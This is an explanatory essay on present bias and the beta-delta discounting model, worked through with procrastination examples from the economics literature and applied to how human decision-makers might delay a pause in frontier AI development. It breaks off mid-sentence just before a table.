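# Procrastination on Costly Precautions: Present Bias and the Timing of an AI Pause

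## What is present bias, and why might it matter for an AI pause?

Present bias is the tendency, at every point in time, to give extra weight to what happens immediately over anything that happens later. Economists use it to explain why people put off unpleasant work that they think is worth doing. It may also matter for a temporary halt to AI development, because people who discuss one usually describe it as a precaution with immediate downsides and later benefits. Present bias leads people to delay tasks of this kind.

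In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin asked readers to imagine choosing between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April. On 1 February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off for two weeks and do the eight. The example rests on introspection, not an experiment, but it isolates present bias well, because the only difference between the two occasions is that the seven hours would now start today. The work is the same, and nobody has learned anything new in between.

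### The β, δ formula

The ordinary economic account of impatience cannot produce this switch. Under exponential discounting, each further period of delay reduces the value of a thing by the same factor, δ (delta), a number no greater than 1. If uₜ stands for a person's satisfaction, or utility, in period t, that person ranks courses of action in period t by the sum

Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …

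In the April example, with δ as the daily discount factor, the person compares a burden of 7 with one of 8δ¹⁴ on 1 April. On 1 February, 59 days earlier, the person compares 7δ⁵⁹ with 8δ⁷³. Dividing both by δ⁵⁹ gives 7 and 8δ¹⁴ again, so the preference must be the same on both dates. A very impatient person might prefer the eight later hours, but would have preferred them in February too. That preference requires a δ below about 0.9905, which means that something a year away counts for roughly 3 per cent of what it would count for today. Discounting that steep hardly fits anyone who saves for old age.

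Economists call these stable preferences time-consistent. Crawford (2014) points out in *Now or Later?* that a time-consistent planner may well act differently on new information. But the planner keeps the same ranking of complete plans, including plans of the form "do this if the news is good and that if it is bad".

Present bias enters through a second factor, β (beta):

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

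β lies between 0 and 1 and marks down everything after the current period by the same proportion. With β = 1 the formula collapses into exponential discounting. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, plots it for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives successive periods the weights 1, 0.594, 0.588, 0.582 and so on. Nearly all the fall comes in the single step from now to next; after that each period loses only one per cent on the one before. And because "now" moves, a period that had a weight of 0.594 yesterday has a weight of 1 today.

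Set β = ½ and δ = 1 and the April choice reverses in two lines:

- On 1 February: ½ × 7 = 3.5 against ½ × 8 = 4, so seven hours on 1 April is the lighter burden.
- On 1 April: 7 against ½ × 8 = 4, so eight hours on 15 April is the lighter burden.

In February, β multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, but on 1 April it multiplies only the later option. Any β below ⅞ gives the same reversal, so the bias need not be strong.

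Some of the evidence that people discount in this way comes from questions about money. Crawford reports a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people what sum in a month would be as good as $15 today. A typical answer was $20, an annual discount rate of 345 per cent. For a wait of ten years, the typical answer was $100, or about 19 per cent a year, and no single δ fits both answers. Those choices were hypothetical, but Crawford also describes an experiment with real ones, in which Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman let subjects pick from 24 highbrow and lowbrow films. When choosing for the same evening, 66 per cent took a lowbrow film, compared with 37 per cent for the following Tuesday and 29 per cent for the Tuesday after that. Both studies concern pleasures that people could have at once rather than work they could escape.

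### Immediate costs and immediate rewards

Present bias can make people act too late or too early, depending on whether the cost or the benefit of a task comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the term "immediate costs" for tasks whose cost comes when a person does them and whose benefit comes later, such as mowing a lawn or writing a paper. Seeing a film or taking a holiday brings an immediate reward, and any cost comes later.

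Write v for the benefit of a task and c for its cost, and keep δ = 1. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the value of each option as the agent sees it in the current period:

| | Doing it now | Doing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | βv − c | βv − βc |
| Immediate reward | v − βc | βv − βc |

If we divide the first row by β, the agent compares v − c/β today with v − c later, so present bias inflates the cost of acting today. With β = ½, the cost counts double if the agent acts now and only once if the agent acts next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin define procrastination as waiting in a period when a time-consistent agent with the same long-run preferences would act. They call the opposite error, acting when one should wait, "preproperation".

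In Crawford's example, exercising takes effort valued at 6 on the day and brings benefits worth 8 afterwards. With β = ½, exercising today is worth ½ × 8 − 6 = −2, so the agent declines. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (8 − 6) = +1, so the agent plans to do it then. But when tomorrow comes, exercising that day is again worth −2, and the agent puts it off again. A time-consistent agent would value exercising today at 8 − 6 = 2 and would do it.

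This case is extreme because, when the day comes, the agent would rather never exercise than start. If the benefit is 14 instead, exercising today is worth +1, which is better than never exercising, but exercising tomorrow is worth +4, which is better still. Whether the agent waits then depends on whether it expects to follow through tomorrow.

### Three kinds of agent

Economists handle that question by treating one person as a series of decision-makers, one for each period, who each control only what happens in their own period. The agents in the model differ in what they expect their later selves to do.

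A time-consistent agent has β = 1. Its plans do not change just because time has passed, so its choices are the benchmark for when a task should be done. A naive agent has β below 1 but believes it will have no present bias from the next period on. A sophisticated agent has the same β but correctly predicts its future present bias. The naive and sophisticated agents therefore have the same preferences at every moment and differ only in their forecasts.

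On 1 February, all three agents in the April example want to do the seven hours of work on 1 April. The time-consistent and naive agents both expect to do it, but on the day the time-consistent agent does it and the naive agent puts it off. The sophisticated agent knows in February that, without some commitment, they will put it off too. Suppose a friend offers to hold a deposit and keep it if the work is not finished on 1 April. The sophisticated agent has a reason to accept, but the naive agent sees no point because they already expect to do the work.

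People do make such arrangements. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that lock money away until December) as signs of sophistication, but they also note that people keep overestimating their future willpower. As an example of this overestimation, Crawford cites DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of health clubs, where members paid about $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. The price alone does not prove naivety, because a shrewd member might choose a flat fee so that each visit costs nothing on the day. That motive less easily explains why members were slow to cancel after they had stopped going.

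Most people are probably partially naive, meaning that they expect some present bias in future but underestimate it. Sarver writes β̂ for the β that an agent expects to have in future. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a naive agent has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive agent has a β̂ between the two.

One can fairly ask why the time-consistent agent should set the standard, since the person who postpones the work on 1 April does prefer, that day, to postpone it. O'Donoghue and Rabin answer that present bias is meant to capture day-to-day lapses, and that the natural standpoint is the person's view of all the dates before any of them has arrived. Crawford says that most behavioural economists agree, though some think it wrong to overrule the present self, and he reminds his audience that economists got to define "bias".

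### Where the model came from

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth and is free to reconsider it later. He proved that the person will keep to the plan only if he discounts all future dates at a constant rate, and will otherwise keep revising it. Strotz called people who never notice that they do this spendthrifts. Those who do notice can bind themselves in advance or settle for the best plan that they will actually follow. He called the tendency to put off unpleasant things until the next day the "mañana effect". He also admitted that he had his own university salary spread over twelve months when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest.

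The β, δ formula was first used to model the decisions of a whole society and only later applied to one person's self-control. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, used it to model altruism between generations. In their model, the present generation gives its own consumption full weight and marks down that of all its descendants. They called the case without a markdown "perfect altruism". According to *Perfect and total altruism* (2008), Frank Ramsey had studied this case in his 1928 theory of saving.

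Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) applied the idea to procrastination, showing how a person can put off a task day after day. His preferences amount to the formula with δ = 1, although he described the problem as one of salience, in which today's costs seem larger than they are. In 1997 Laibson used Phelps and Pollak's formula to study saving, and named it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates the curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. He observed that American households held over two-thirds of their assets in houses, pensions and other forms that they could not quickly spend, and he treated such assets as a way for people to limit their own future spending. He used this to explain why consumption tracks income, and suggested that savings rates in the United States might be falling because new financial products had made wealth easier to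 access. Akerlof had assumed naive agents and Laibson sophisticated ones, and O'Donoghue and Rabin objected that neither had argued for the choice. Their 1999 paper compared both types of agent on the same task to separate the effects of present bias from those of agents' forecasts of their own behavior.

### What an AI pause is

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training or deploying more capable frontier AI systems, by one or more companies or states. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, and deployment is its release to users. A company that halted only deployment could keep building more capable systems for its own use.

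Proposals for an AI pause take several forms. A fixed halt starts on a given date and lasts for a stated time. For example, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for a halt of at least six months. Under a halt triggered by a capability, developers or governments agree beforehand to stop work if a system passes some test, such as carrying out a specified dangerous task, and to resume once adequate safeguards exist. Other proposals would slow development by limiting the computing power used for new models or by lengthening the testing between models. Although a slowdown is not strictly a halt, it is included here because it similarly trades progress now for safety later.

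On the usual account, an AI pause would mean losing growth, revenue, and the useful things that better systems would have done in the meantime. Supporters hope it would give people time to do safety research and write rules, and so lower the risk of serious harm. People disagree about whether the benefits would outweigh the losses.

The argument that present bias will delay a pause runs as follows:

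1. An AI pause costs now and pays later.
2. Those who would decide on it are present-biased.
3. They do not foresee their own future present bias.
4. Therefore they will keep putting a pause off, even if they judge it worthwhile.

In the model's terms, the first premise is that a pause is an immediate-cost task. The second is that company boards, ministers and others with the power to stop have a β below 1. The third is that these people are naive. If they were sophisticated instead, they would know that "next year" might mean the year after and could take that into account when deciding whether to wait.

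The words "even if they judge it worthwhile" limit the conclusion to timing. A government is not procrastinating if it declines to pause because it expects the losses to exceed the gains, or if it waits because it has good reason to think a later pause would achieve more. A time-consistent agent would also wait in the second case. Outside observers may be unable to tell either government from a procrastinating one for years.

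## Why does a naive agent put off a costly task again and again?

A naive agent keeps putting off a costly task because each time it expects to do the task next time. Waiting makes sense given that expectation, but the expectation keeps turning out wrong because the agent does not foresee its own present bias.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a person who goes to the cinema every Saturday but must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report for work, and so miss that week's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this week, a good one next week, a great one the week after and, best of all, a Johnny Depp film in the fourth week. Missing these films means losing 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of utility respectively. The report brings the same reward at work whenever the person writes it, so only the loss from the missed film matters in choosing when to write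 it.

A time-consistent agent picks the lowest of the four costs. It writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film.

Now take a naive agent with β = ½ and δ = 1. Each week it compares the full cost of writing the report today with half the cost of writing it on a later Saturday:

| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cheapest later date, as seen today | What the agent does |
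|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 (second Saturday) | Waits, planning to write next week |
| Second | 5 | ½ × 8 = 4 (third Saturday) | Waits, planning to write next week |
| Third | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 (fourth Saturday) | Waits, planning to write next week |
| Fourth | 13 | None left | Writes the report |

The agent sees the three lesser films and misses the one it most wanted to see. It would not have chosen this outcome on the first Saturday, when the cost of writing the report in the last week was ½ × 13 = 6.5, more than twice the cost of 3 for writing it at once. The agent waited because it compared 3 with 2.5, the cost of a plan it did not carry out.

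A slight change in β can also move the report from the first Saturday to the last. On the first Saturday the agent waits only if 5β is less than 3, so an agent with a β of 0.6 or more writes the report straight away. An agent with a lower β waits on all of the first three Saturdays, so no value of β makes a naive agent write the report on the second or third.

### Naive agents never act first

The same ordering holds for any immediate-cost task that a person must do once by a deadline, whether its costs and rewards rise, fall or jump about. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a naive agent never does such a task earlier than a time-consistent agent. The proof is short. Let v and c be the reward and cost of acting now, and let v* and c* be the reward and cost in the best later period, which is when both agents expect to act if they wait. With δ = 1:

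- The time-consistent agent acts now if v − c is at least v* − c*.
- The naive agent acts now if βv − c is at least β(v* − c*). Dividing by β, this means that v − c/β is at least v* − c*.

The naive agent's condition is harder to meet because c/β is larger than c. The time-consistent agent therefore never acts later than the naive agent, though the two may act at the same time, as in the cinema example when β is 0.7.

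Naive delay can also produce choices that no time-consistent person would make, however impatient. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with three periods, β = ½, immediate costs and delayed rewards. Doing the task brings a reward of 1 at no cost in the first period, a reward of 8 at a cost of 5 in the second, and no reward at a cost of 1 in the third. At the start, acting is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 and planning to act in the second period is worth ½ × (8 − 5) = 1.5, so the agent waits. In the second period, acting is worth ½ × 8 − 5 = −1 and leaving the task to the third is worth ½ × (0 − 1) = −0.5, so the agent waits again. It ends up doing the task at a cost of 1 for no reward, when it could have had a reward of 1 at no cost in the first period. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that choices like these can reveal present bias even in naive agents, who would not pay to commit themselves in advance.

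### Akerlof's parcel

In the cinema example, the cost of writing the report rises every week. Akerlof had already shown in 1991 that a naive agent can keep waiting even when the cost of the task stays the same. He used an example from his own life. While living abroad, he needed to send a box of clothes to his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. The New Yorker quotes his recollection that "each morning for over eight months" he decided to send it the next morning.

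Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, give a slightly simplified version of his model. Every day without the box costs x, because nobody can use what is in it. Sending the box takes a single effort of c, but on the day itself that effort looks b times as large, where b is greater than 1. If Akerlof sends the box today, he faces an apparent cost of bc. If he sends it tomorrow, he expects a cost of c plus one more day's x. He therefore waits whenever

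(b − 1)c > x

The left side is the extra weight he gives to today's effort, and the right side is the cost of one day's delay. Suppose that c = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.25. Today's effort then looks 2.5 worse than tomorrow's, while a day's delay costs only 1, so he waits. Because the inequality doesn't depend on the date, if he waits on the first day, he will wait on every later day until he reaches a deadline or the costs change. Without the extra weight, b would equal 1, the left side would be zero, and he would send the box on the first day.

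In Akerlof's case, the effort required did fall. Another friend was sending some things to the United States and let him add the box to the shipment, so he finally sent it. By then he had made the same false forecast well over 200 times.

The factor b plays the same role as 1/β, so b = 1.25 corresponds to β = 0.8. The main difference is that Akerlof gives extra weight only to today's effort, whereas the β, δ formula also gives extra weight to the part of any cost of delay that falls today.

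### What happens without a deadline

Many worthwhile tasks have no final date, and a naive agent may then never do them. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, analyse a task that costs c in the period when the agent does it and yields a benefit of v in every later period. Looking ahead from today, those benefits add up to δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which equals δv/(1 − δ). With present bias, the agent values its options as follows:

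- Acting now is worth βδv/(1 − δ) − c.
- Acting next period is worth βδ × [δv/(1 − δ) − c].
- Never acting is worth 0.

The agent would rather act now than never if c is below βδv/(1 − δ).

If a naive agent waits one period, it loses that period's benefit, which is worth βδv to it today. It also replaces a cost of c today with a cost next period that feels like only βδc. Waiting therefore looks better if c − βδc > βδv, that is, if c > βδv/(1 − βδ).

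If the cost lies between these two bounds,

βδv/(1 − βδ) < c < βδv/(1 − δ)

the agent would rather act now than never, but would rather act next period than now. It is naive, so it expects to follow through, and it waits. Next period it faces exactly the same comparison and waits again. It never does the task, although at every moment it would prefer doing it at once to never doing it.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 once and then yields 1 a year, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97. The cost lies between the lower bound of 0.776/0.224, or about 3.46, and the upper bound of 0.776/0.03, or about 25.9. Acting now is worth 25.87 − 10 = 15.87 to the agent, acting next year is worth 0.776 × (32.33 − 10) = 17.33, and acting in two years is worth 16.81. The agent therefore plans to take the precaution next year, and it makes the same plan every year.

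The difference between 15.87 and 17.33 comes from two effects of waiting a year. The agent loses a benefit that it values at 0.78, but the cost feels 2.24 smaller. The benefits after the first year are the same either way. A time-consistent agent would take the precaution at once, because waiting would lose it 0.97 and save only 0.30, since a cost of 10 next year feels like 9.70 today.

Changing the cost while keeping everything else the same gives four different cases:

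| Cost | Acting now is worth | Acting next year is worth | Naive agent | Time-consistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.87 | 22.76 | Acts at once | Acts at once |
| 10 | 15.87 | 17.33 | Always plans to act next year | Acts at once |
| 30 | −4.13 | 1.81 | Always plans to act next year | Acts at once |
| 35 | −9.13 | −2.07 | Never plans to act | Never acts |

When the task costs 30, the naive agent is like the person in Crawford's exercise example, who would rather never exercise than start today. In their 2000 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin use the word "procrastination" only for tasks that the agent would rather do now than never, such as the one that costs 10, so this case does not count.

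The band exists only because of present bias. With β = 1, both bounds equal δv/(1 − δ), which is 32.3 here, so a time-consistent agent either acts at once or never wants to act. Ordinary impatience can make someone reject this task, but not keep planning to do it next year.

So inaction alone reveals little about what a person wants. The naive agents facing costs of 10 and 35 both never do the task, though only the first thinks it is well worth doing. Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, using the weak axiom of revealed preference. O'Donoghue and Rabin jokingly propose a "Weak Axiom of Revealed Procrastination", which holds that you can infer little about whether someone would prefer to do a task from their failure to do it. An observer might learn more from the person's plans, since the first agent keeps setting dates for the task and the second never does.

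### Why it matters how often the agent can decide

The lower bound of 3.46 assumes that the agent faces the choice once a year. If it can decide every month instead, and the whole cost still falls within the month when it acts, the benefit is 1/12 a month and the monthly δ is the twelfth root of 0.97, or about 0.9975. With β still at 0.8, the lower bound drops to about 0.33, while the upper bound rises only slightly, to about 26.2. An agent facing a cost of 1 or 2, which would have acted at once under yearly decisions, now waits forever.

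The bound drops because a shorter interval greatly reduces the benefit lost with each delay but only slightly reduces the appeal of delaying. Putting off a cost of 10 for a month makes it seem 2.02 smaller, nearly as much as the 2.24 for a year, because β applies in full as soon as the cost is no longer immediate. But the agent values the benefit lost in a month's delay at only 0.07, compared with 0.78 for a year's delay.

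| How often the agent decides | Lowest cost that it puts off for ever |
|---|---|
| Every year | about 3.46 |
| Every month | about 0.33 |
| Every week | about 0.08 |
| Every day | about 0.01 |

A weak bias also matters more when decisions are frequent. With yearly decisions, a naive agent whose β is above about 0.94 takes the precaution that costs 10 immediately. With monthly decisions, even an agent with a β of 0.99 puts it off forever.

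An agent that would keep delaying if it could act at any time may act promptly if opportunities are rare. If the agent with β = 0.8 could act only once every four years, it would take the first chance, because it values acting today at 15.87 and acting four years from now at 15.82.

These figures assume that β stays the same as the interval shrinks, so that a cost next month feels almost as remote as a cost next year. The formula does not specify how long "now" lasts, and researchers would have to find that out by observing people. The figures also assume that the whole cost falls within a single interval. Suppose the agent pays the cost in twelve equal monthly parts, cannot stop once it has begun, and starts to receive the benefit after a month. Only a twelfth of the cost is then immediate, and the lower bound for the total cost rises back to about 3.6, close to its value with yearly decisions.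 Delay therefore depends on how much of the cost falls before the next chance to decide.

Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model the limit in which the interval between decisions shrinks to zero, so the agent can act at any instant and "now" lasts no time. The reward is fixed, but the cost moves up and down at random. A time-consistent agent waits to act until the cost falls below a certain level, so some waiting is sensible even without present bias. A naive agent never completes the task unless the cost is exactly zero.

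The proof compares the value of acting now with the value of waiting. Let V be the value of the reward to a time-consistent agent and x the current cost. The naive agent values acting now at βV − x. It believes that it will be time-consistent an instant later, and a time-consistent agent can always get at least V − x by acting immediately. It therefore values waiting at no less than β(V − x), or βV − βx. For any positive x, this is more than βV − x, so the naive agent waits.

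When Hyndman and Bisin add a deadline, the naive agent waits until the last moment and then does the task only if the cost is not too high. The person in the cinema example wrote the report only because it was compulsory. The limit describes an extreme case, since few real tasks impose their whole cost in an instant. A task that takes an afternoon or a year still has a lower bound above zero, for the same reason that splitting the cost into monthly parts raised the bound.

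### Would repeated failure teach the agent?

An agent that has planned each year for ten years to act the next year has been wrong ten times, and one might expect it to notice. If it realized that its latest plan would fail too, it would have to compare acting now with waiting much longer than a year, and it might act.

In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that this objection has some merit, but they suspect that the matter is complicated. They note that people seem able to know a general lesson without applying it to the case in front of them. Someone may know that they always underestimate how long projects take and still be too optimistic about the current one. In their 2000 paper, they say that people probably do learn, but slowly, and that what they learn in one situation does not carry over to others. They also concede that endless delay is an artefact of a simple model,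 because in real life deadlines and learning would often end it.

This reply draws mainly on everyday experience, but the agent's failure to learn is also partly built into the mathematics. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that the agent is completely certain of its mistaken forecast, so no evidence can change its mind. If the agent assigned even a small probability to being present-biased in future, each missed plan would be a reason to raise that probability. Partial learning might still not be enough, since O'Donoghue and Rabin show that an agent with any remaining naivety will put off some tasks indefinitely.

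Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, model an agent that is unsure whether it will be time-consistent in future and may be too confident that it will. In any period it can find out for certain, perhaps by thinking back over its past behaviour, but it cannot do the task in the same period. A time-consistent agent always takes this opportunity when it is useful, but a time-inconsistent agent may put off learning, and may then never do the task either.

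An agent may put off learning about its own self-control if learning is unpleasant. Admitting to weak self-control may hurt a person's self-esteem today and help only later, so the person may delay it like any other costly task. More surprisingly, Christensen and Murooka find that an agent can put off learning even when it costs nothing. Learning today would make the agent more likely to do the task soon, and today's agent may prefer a later date. The agent also overestimates the chance that it will learn and act later, so it sees little harm in waiting.

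This second result does not hold under the β, δ formula. There, today's agent marks down all future periods by the same β, so if the task is worth doing, it wants its next self to do it as soon as possible and has no reason to avoid free information that would help. The result needs a discount curve that keeps flattening over several periods, like the hyperbolic curves that psychologists fit to behaviour. On such a curve, today's agent may want to postpone the task from next week to the week after. The learning objection is therefore stronger against the β, δ formula if learning is free than if it is costly.

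Christensen and Murooka use a choice about education to show how much harm this ignorance can do. Suppose a young person would go to university if they were time-consistent. They are not, and if they knew this, they would do better to start an apprenticeship now. Because they don't know it, they plan to go to university next year, so they turn down the apprenticeship. When the year is up, they put off university again, and they may never complete either.

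The finding depends on how people form beliefs. Christensen and Murooka assume that the agent changes its mind only if it sets aside time to reflect, so it learns nothing from a missed plan alone. They contrast this with a 2011 model by the economist S. Nageeb Ali, in which people update their beliefs automatically. If those people also have a flexible way to commit themselves, they eventually learn the full extent of their self-control problem.

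Some evidence suggests that repetition helps. Hyndman and Bisin describe their earlier experiment, in which people had to do an identical task three times within two weeks. Many participants wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not improve their performance, apparently because they controlled themselves without them. The experiment was short and does not show that people came to know their own β, but participants could complete the task, see how it had gone and start again. Someone who has never got round to a one-off task can learn only from missed plans, and can easily blame each one on an unusually busy week.

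## When does a sophisticated agent act, and can it act too early?

A sophisticated agent does a costly task once it foresees that waiting would lead to a longer delay than it will accept. It never acts later than a naive agent with the same preferences, and often acts sooner. It can even act too soon if the best date lies ahead and it knows it would not act then.

### The four Saturdays, solved backwards

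A sophisticated agent must work out what it would do later before it can decide what to do now. In the cinema example, where the missed films cost 3, 5, 8 and 13 and β = ½, it therefore starts from the last Saturday:

- **Fourth Saturday:** It has no choice left and writes the report.
- **Third Saturday:** Writing costs 8, while leaving the report to the fourth Saturday feels like ½ × 13 = 6.5. It would wait.
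- **Second Saturday:** It knows that it would not write on the third Saturday, so waiting means missing the Johnny Depp film. It compares 5 with 6.5 and writes the report.
- **First Saturday:** It knows that it will write next week, so it compares 3 with ½ × 5 = 2.5 and waits.

The sophisticated agent sees the mediocre film, then writes the report on the second Saturday. A naive agent puts off the report that day because it expects to write it on the third Saturday.

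The sophisticated agent skips the first Saturday because it knows the delay will last only one week. The delay stays short because the agent would give in on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second would therefore mean missing the best film, and that prospect is bad enough to make it write the report then. It has still procrastinated, since a time-consistent agent would have written the report on the first Saturday.

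O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated agent never does a one-off task later than a naive agent with the same β. A naive agent acts only if acting now seems at least as good as acting on any later date, because it believes it could choose any of them. A sophisticated agent compares acting now only with acting on the date it would act if it waited. If acting now is at least as good as acting on any later date, it is at least as good as acting on that one, so the sophisticated agent acts whenever the naive agent does.

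A sophisticated agent responds to what it would do later, so an opportunity it never uses can change its behaviour. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, describe a task whose cost rises by the same proportion each day. Suppose it costs 1 on Thursday and 1.5 on Friday, with β = ½. If Friday is the last chance, then on Thursday the agent compares 1 with 0.75 and waits. If the agent could also do the task on Saturday, at a cost of 2.25, then on Friday it would compare 1.5 with 1.125 and wait until Saturday. On Thursday it therefore compares 1 with 1.125 and does the task at once.

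Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, gives the example of a professor who moves an assignment's deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start later, expecting to use the extra time well. A sophisticated student may foresee that they would otherwise do the assignment just before an important exam, and so finish it sooner than under the old deadline. Freeman proves that adding an opportunity that goes unused can make a sophisticated person act earlier, but it never does so for a naive person. Observers could therefore learn about people's self-knowledge from how they respond to extra time.

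### Tolerance for delay

When a task has no final date, there is no last period from which to work backwards. O'Donoghue and Rabin solve this case by asking how long a wait the agent would accept rather than do the task at once. In the standing example, a precaution costs 10 once and yields 1 a year from the following year, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97. The agent values its options today as follows:

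| When it takes the precaution | Value today |
|---|---|
| Now | 15.87 |
| In one year | 17.33 |
| In two years | 16.81 |
| In three years | 16.31 |
| In four years | 15.82 |

The agent's tolerance for delay is three years, meaning that it would rather wait three years than act now but would not wait four. Each year, a sophisticated agent correctly predicts how long it would wait if it didn't act now. It waits if the delay would be three years or less, and otherwise acts. It takes the precaution within the first four years, whereas a naive agent with the same preferences never takes it.

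The length of the sophisticated agent's delay depends heavily on the cost, though O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the delay as short. With the other numbers unchanged, a cost of 5 gives a tolerance of one year, a cost of 20 gives 17 years, and a cost of 25 gives 62 years. At a cost of 25, acting now is worth only 0.87 more to the agent than never acting, so it will accept a very long wait to avoid the cost today. At a cost of 30, it would rather never act than act now, so it never takes the precaution. It knows this and does not keep planning to act next year.

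Unlike a naive agent, a sophisticated agent is hardly affected by how often it can decide. If it can act every month and the whole cost of 10 still falls within one month, its tolerance is 45 months, so it waits just under four years at most.

### Why the exact year is uncertain

The three-year tolerance limits the delay but does not determine the year in which the agent acts. Suppose the agent expects to act in year 4 or, if it has not acted by then, in year 8, then year 12, and so on. In year 1 it accepts the three-year wait, and in years 2 and 3 it accepts the shorter waits that remain. In year 4 the next wait would be four years, which is too long, so it acts, as it expected.

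But the same reasoning works if the agent expects to act in years 1, 5 and 9, in years 2, 6 and 10, or in years 3, 7 and 11. In each case, its expectations lead it to make choices that confirm them. Economists call such a combination of expectations and choices an equilibrium, and this example has four, each with a different first date. O'Donoghue and Rabin call these strategies "cyclical". The agent's preferences are the same in all four, so we can't predict from them which year it will act first.

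A final date would determine when the agent acts. Suppose the chance to take the precaution lapses after year 40. The agent would act in year 40 rather than never, so it would wait in years 37 to 39 and act in year 36. Repeating this reasoning in four-year steps back from year 36 shows that it acts in year 4. If the chance lapses after year 41 instead, the same reasoning leads to year 1, so extending the deadline by one year makes the agent act three years earlier.

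Sarver finds a similar pattern when the cost of a task rises by 50% each period and β = ½. A sophisticated agent acts in the first period if the number of periods is odd, and in the second if it is even. Sarver thinks this pattern may be unrealistic and suggests that it results partly from the fixed, fully predictable schedule. In a 2009 model by Carroll and colleagues that includes uncertainty, the agent instead applies the same threshold in every period.

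Another way to avoid the cycles is to let the agent act with a fixed probability each year, about 0.245 in the standing example. At this rate, the expected wait is just long enough to make the agent indifferent between acting and waiting, so it is willing to leave the decision to chance. The delay is then no longer limited to four years. The agent has about a 32 per cent chance of not having acted after four years, and a 6 per cent chance after ten. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, prefers this approach because he finds the patterns that come from reasoning backwards unconvincing.

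The guarantee that the agent acts within four years also depends on its keeping the same expectation from one year to the next. Suppose that in year 1 it expects to act in years 2, 6 and 10, but in year 2 it expects to act in years 3, 7 and 11. Each expectation is reasonable on its own, and each makes waiting one year look acceptable. If the agent keeps changing its expectation like this, it never acts, even though it knows its β exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by assuming that the agent's beliefs about any future year stay the same.

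### Acting too early

In the cinema example and the standing example, the best time to act is the first period, so nobody can act too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which it is better to wait. A person must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be better if they have a whole day for it, so the reward is 12 if they write it on Friday night and 18 if they write it on either of the other days. Writing it means missing that day's sports broadcast, and the broadcasts improve over the weekend, so the cost is 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday.

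A time-consistent agent compares 12 − 3 = 9, 18 − 8 = 10 and 18 − 13 = 5, and writes the paper on Saturday. The two present-biased agents, with β = ½, see the following values:

| | Write on Friday | Write on Saturday | Write on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| As seen on Friday | ½ × 12 − 3 = 3 | ½ × 10 = 5 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| As seen on Saturday | – | ½ × 18 − 8 = 1 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |

On Friday, both agents most want to write the paper on Saturday. The naive agent expects to do so and waits, but on Saturday it prefers Sunday, so it writes the paper then. The sophisticated agent knows on Friday that it would put the paper off on Saturday. It therefore chooses between Friday, worth 3, and Sunday, worth 2.5, and writes the paper on Friday.

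Acting on Friday is too early by the agent's own long-run standard, because long-run utility, which ignores β, is 9 for Friday and 10 for Saturday. The agent acts at once anyway because it cannot trust itself to wait only one day. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol" and think it is likely in real life, especially when people can act only on a few separate dates. Acting too early lowers this agent's long-run utility by 1, while delay lowers the naive agent's by 5.

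A more severe present bias can make a sophisticated agent act earlier. In this example, an agent with a β of 8/13 (about 0.615) or more writes the paper on Saturday, as a time-consistent agent would. With a β between about 0.43 and 0.615 it writes on Friday, and with a lower β it waits until Sunday. An observer who saw someone finish on Friday night could easily conclude that they had no present bias.

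### A little naivete

Suppose a partially naive agent in the standing example has a true β of 0.8 but believes that its β will be 0.84 from next year on. To predict its own behaviour, it works out what a sophisticated agent with a β of 0.84 would do. That agent would value acting immediately at 17.16, waiting two years at 17.65 and waiting three years at 17.12. It would accept a wait of two years but not three, so the partially naive agent expects that in every third year it will act if it has not already done so.

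Suppose the agent expects to be willing to act in years 3, 6 and 9. In years 1 and 2 it waits, as it expected to. It expected that in year 3 it would value acting at 17.16 and waiting at 17.12, and so would act. But when year 3 comes, its β is 0.8 again, so it values acting now at 15.87 and acting in year 6 at 16.31, and it waits. The same thing happens in years 6 and 9. The agent never expects to wait more than three years and is always willing to wait three years, so it never takes the precaution.

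O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this happens whenever an agent expects its future tolerance for delay to be at least one period shorter than its actual tolerance. With a true β of 0.8, the agent's belief about its future β has the following effects:
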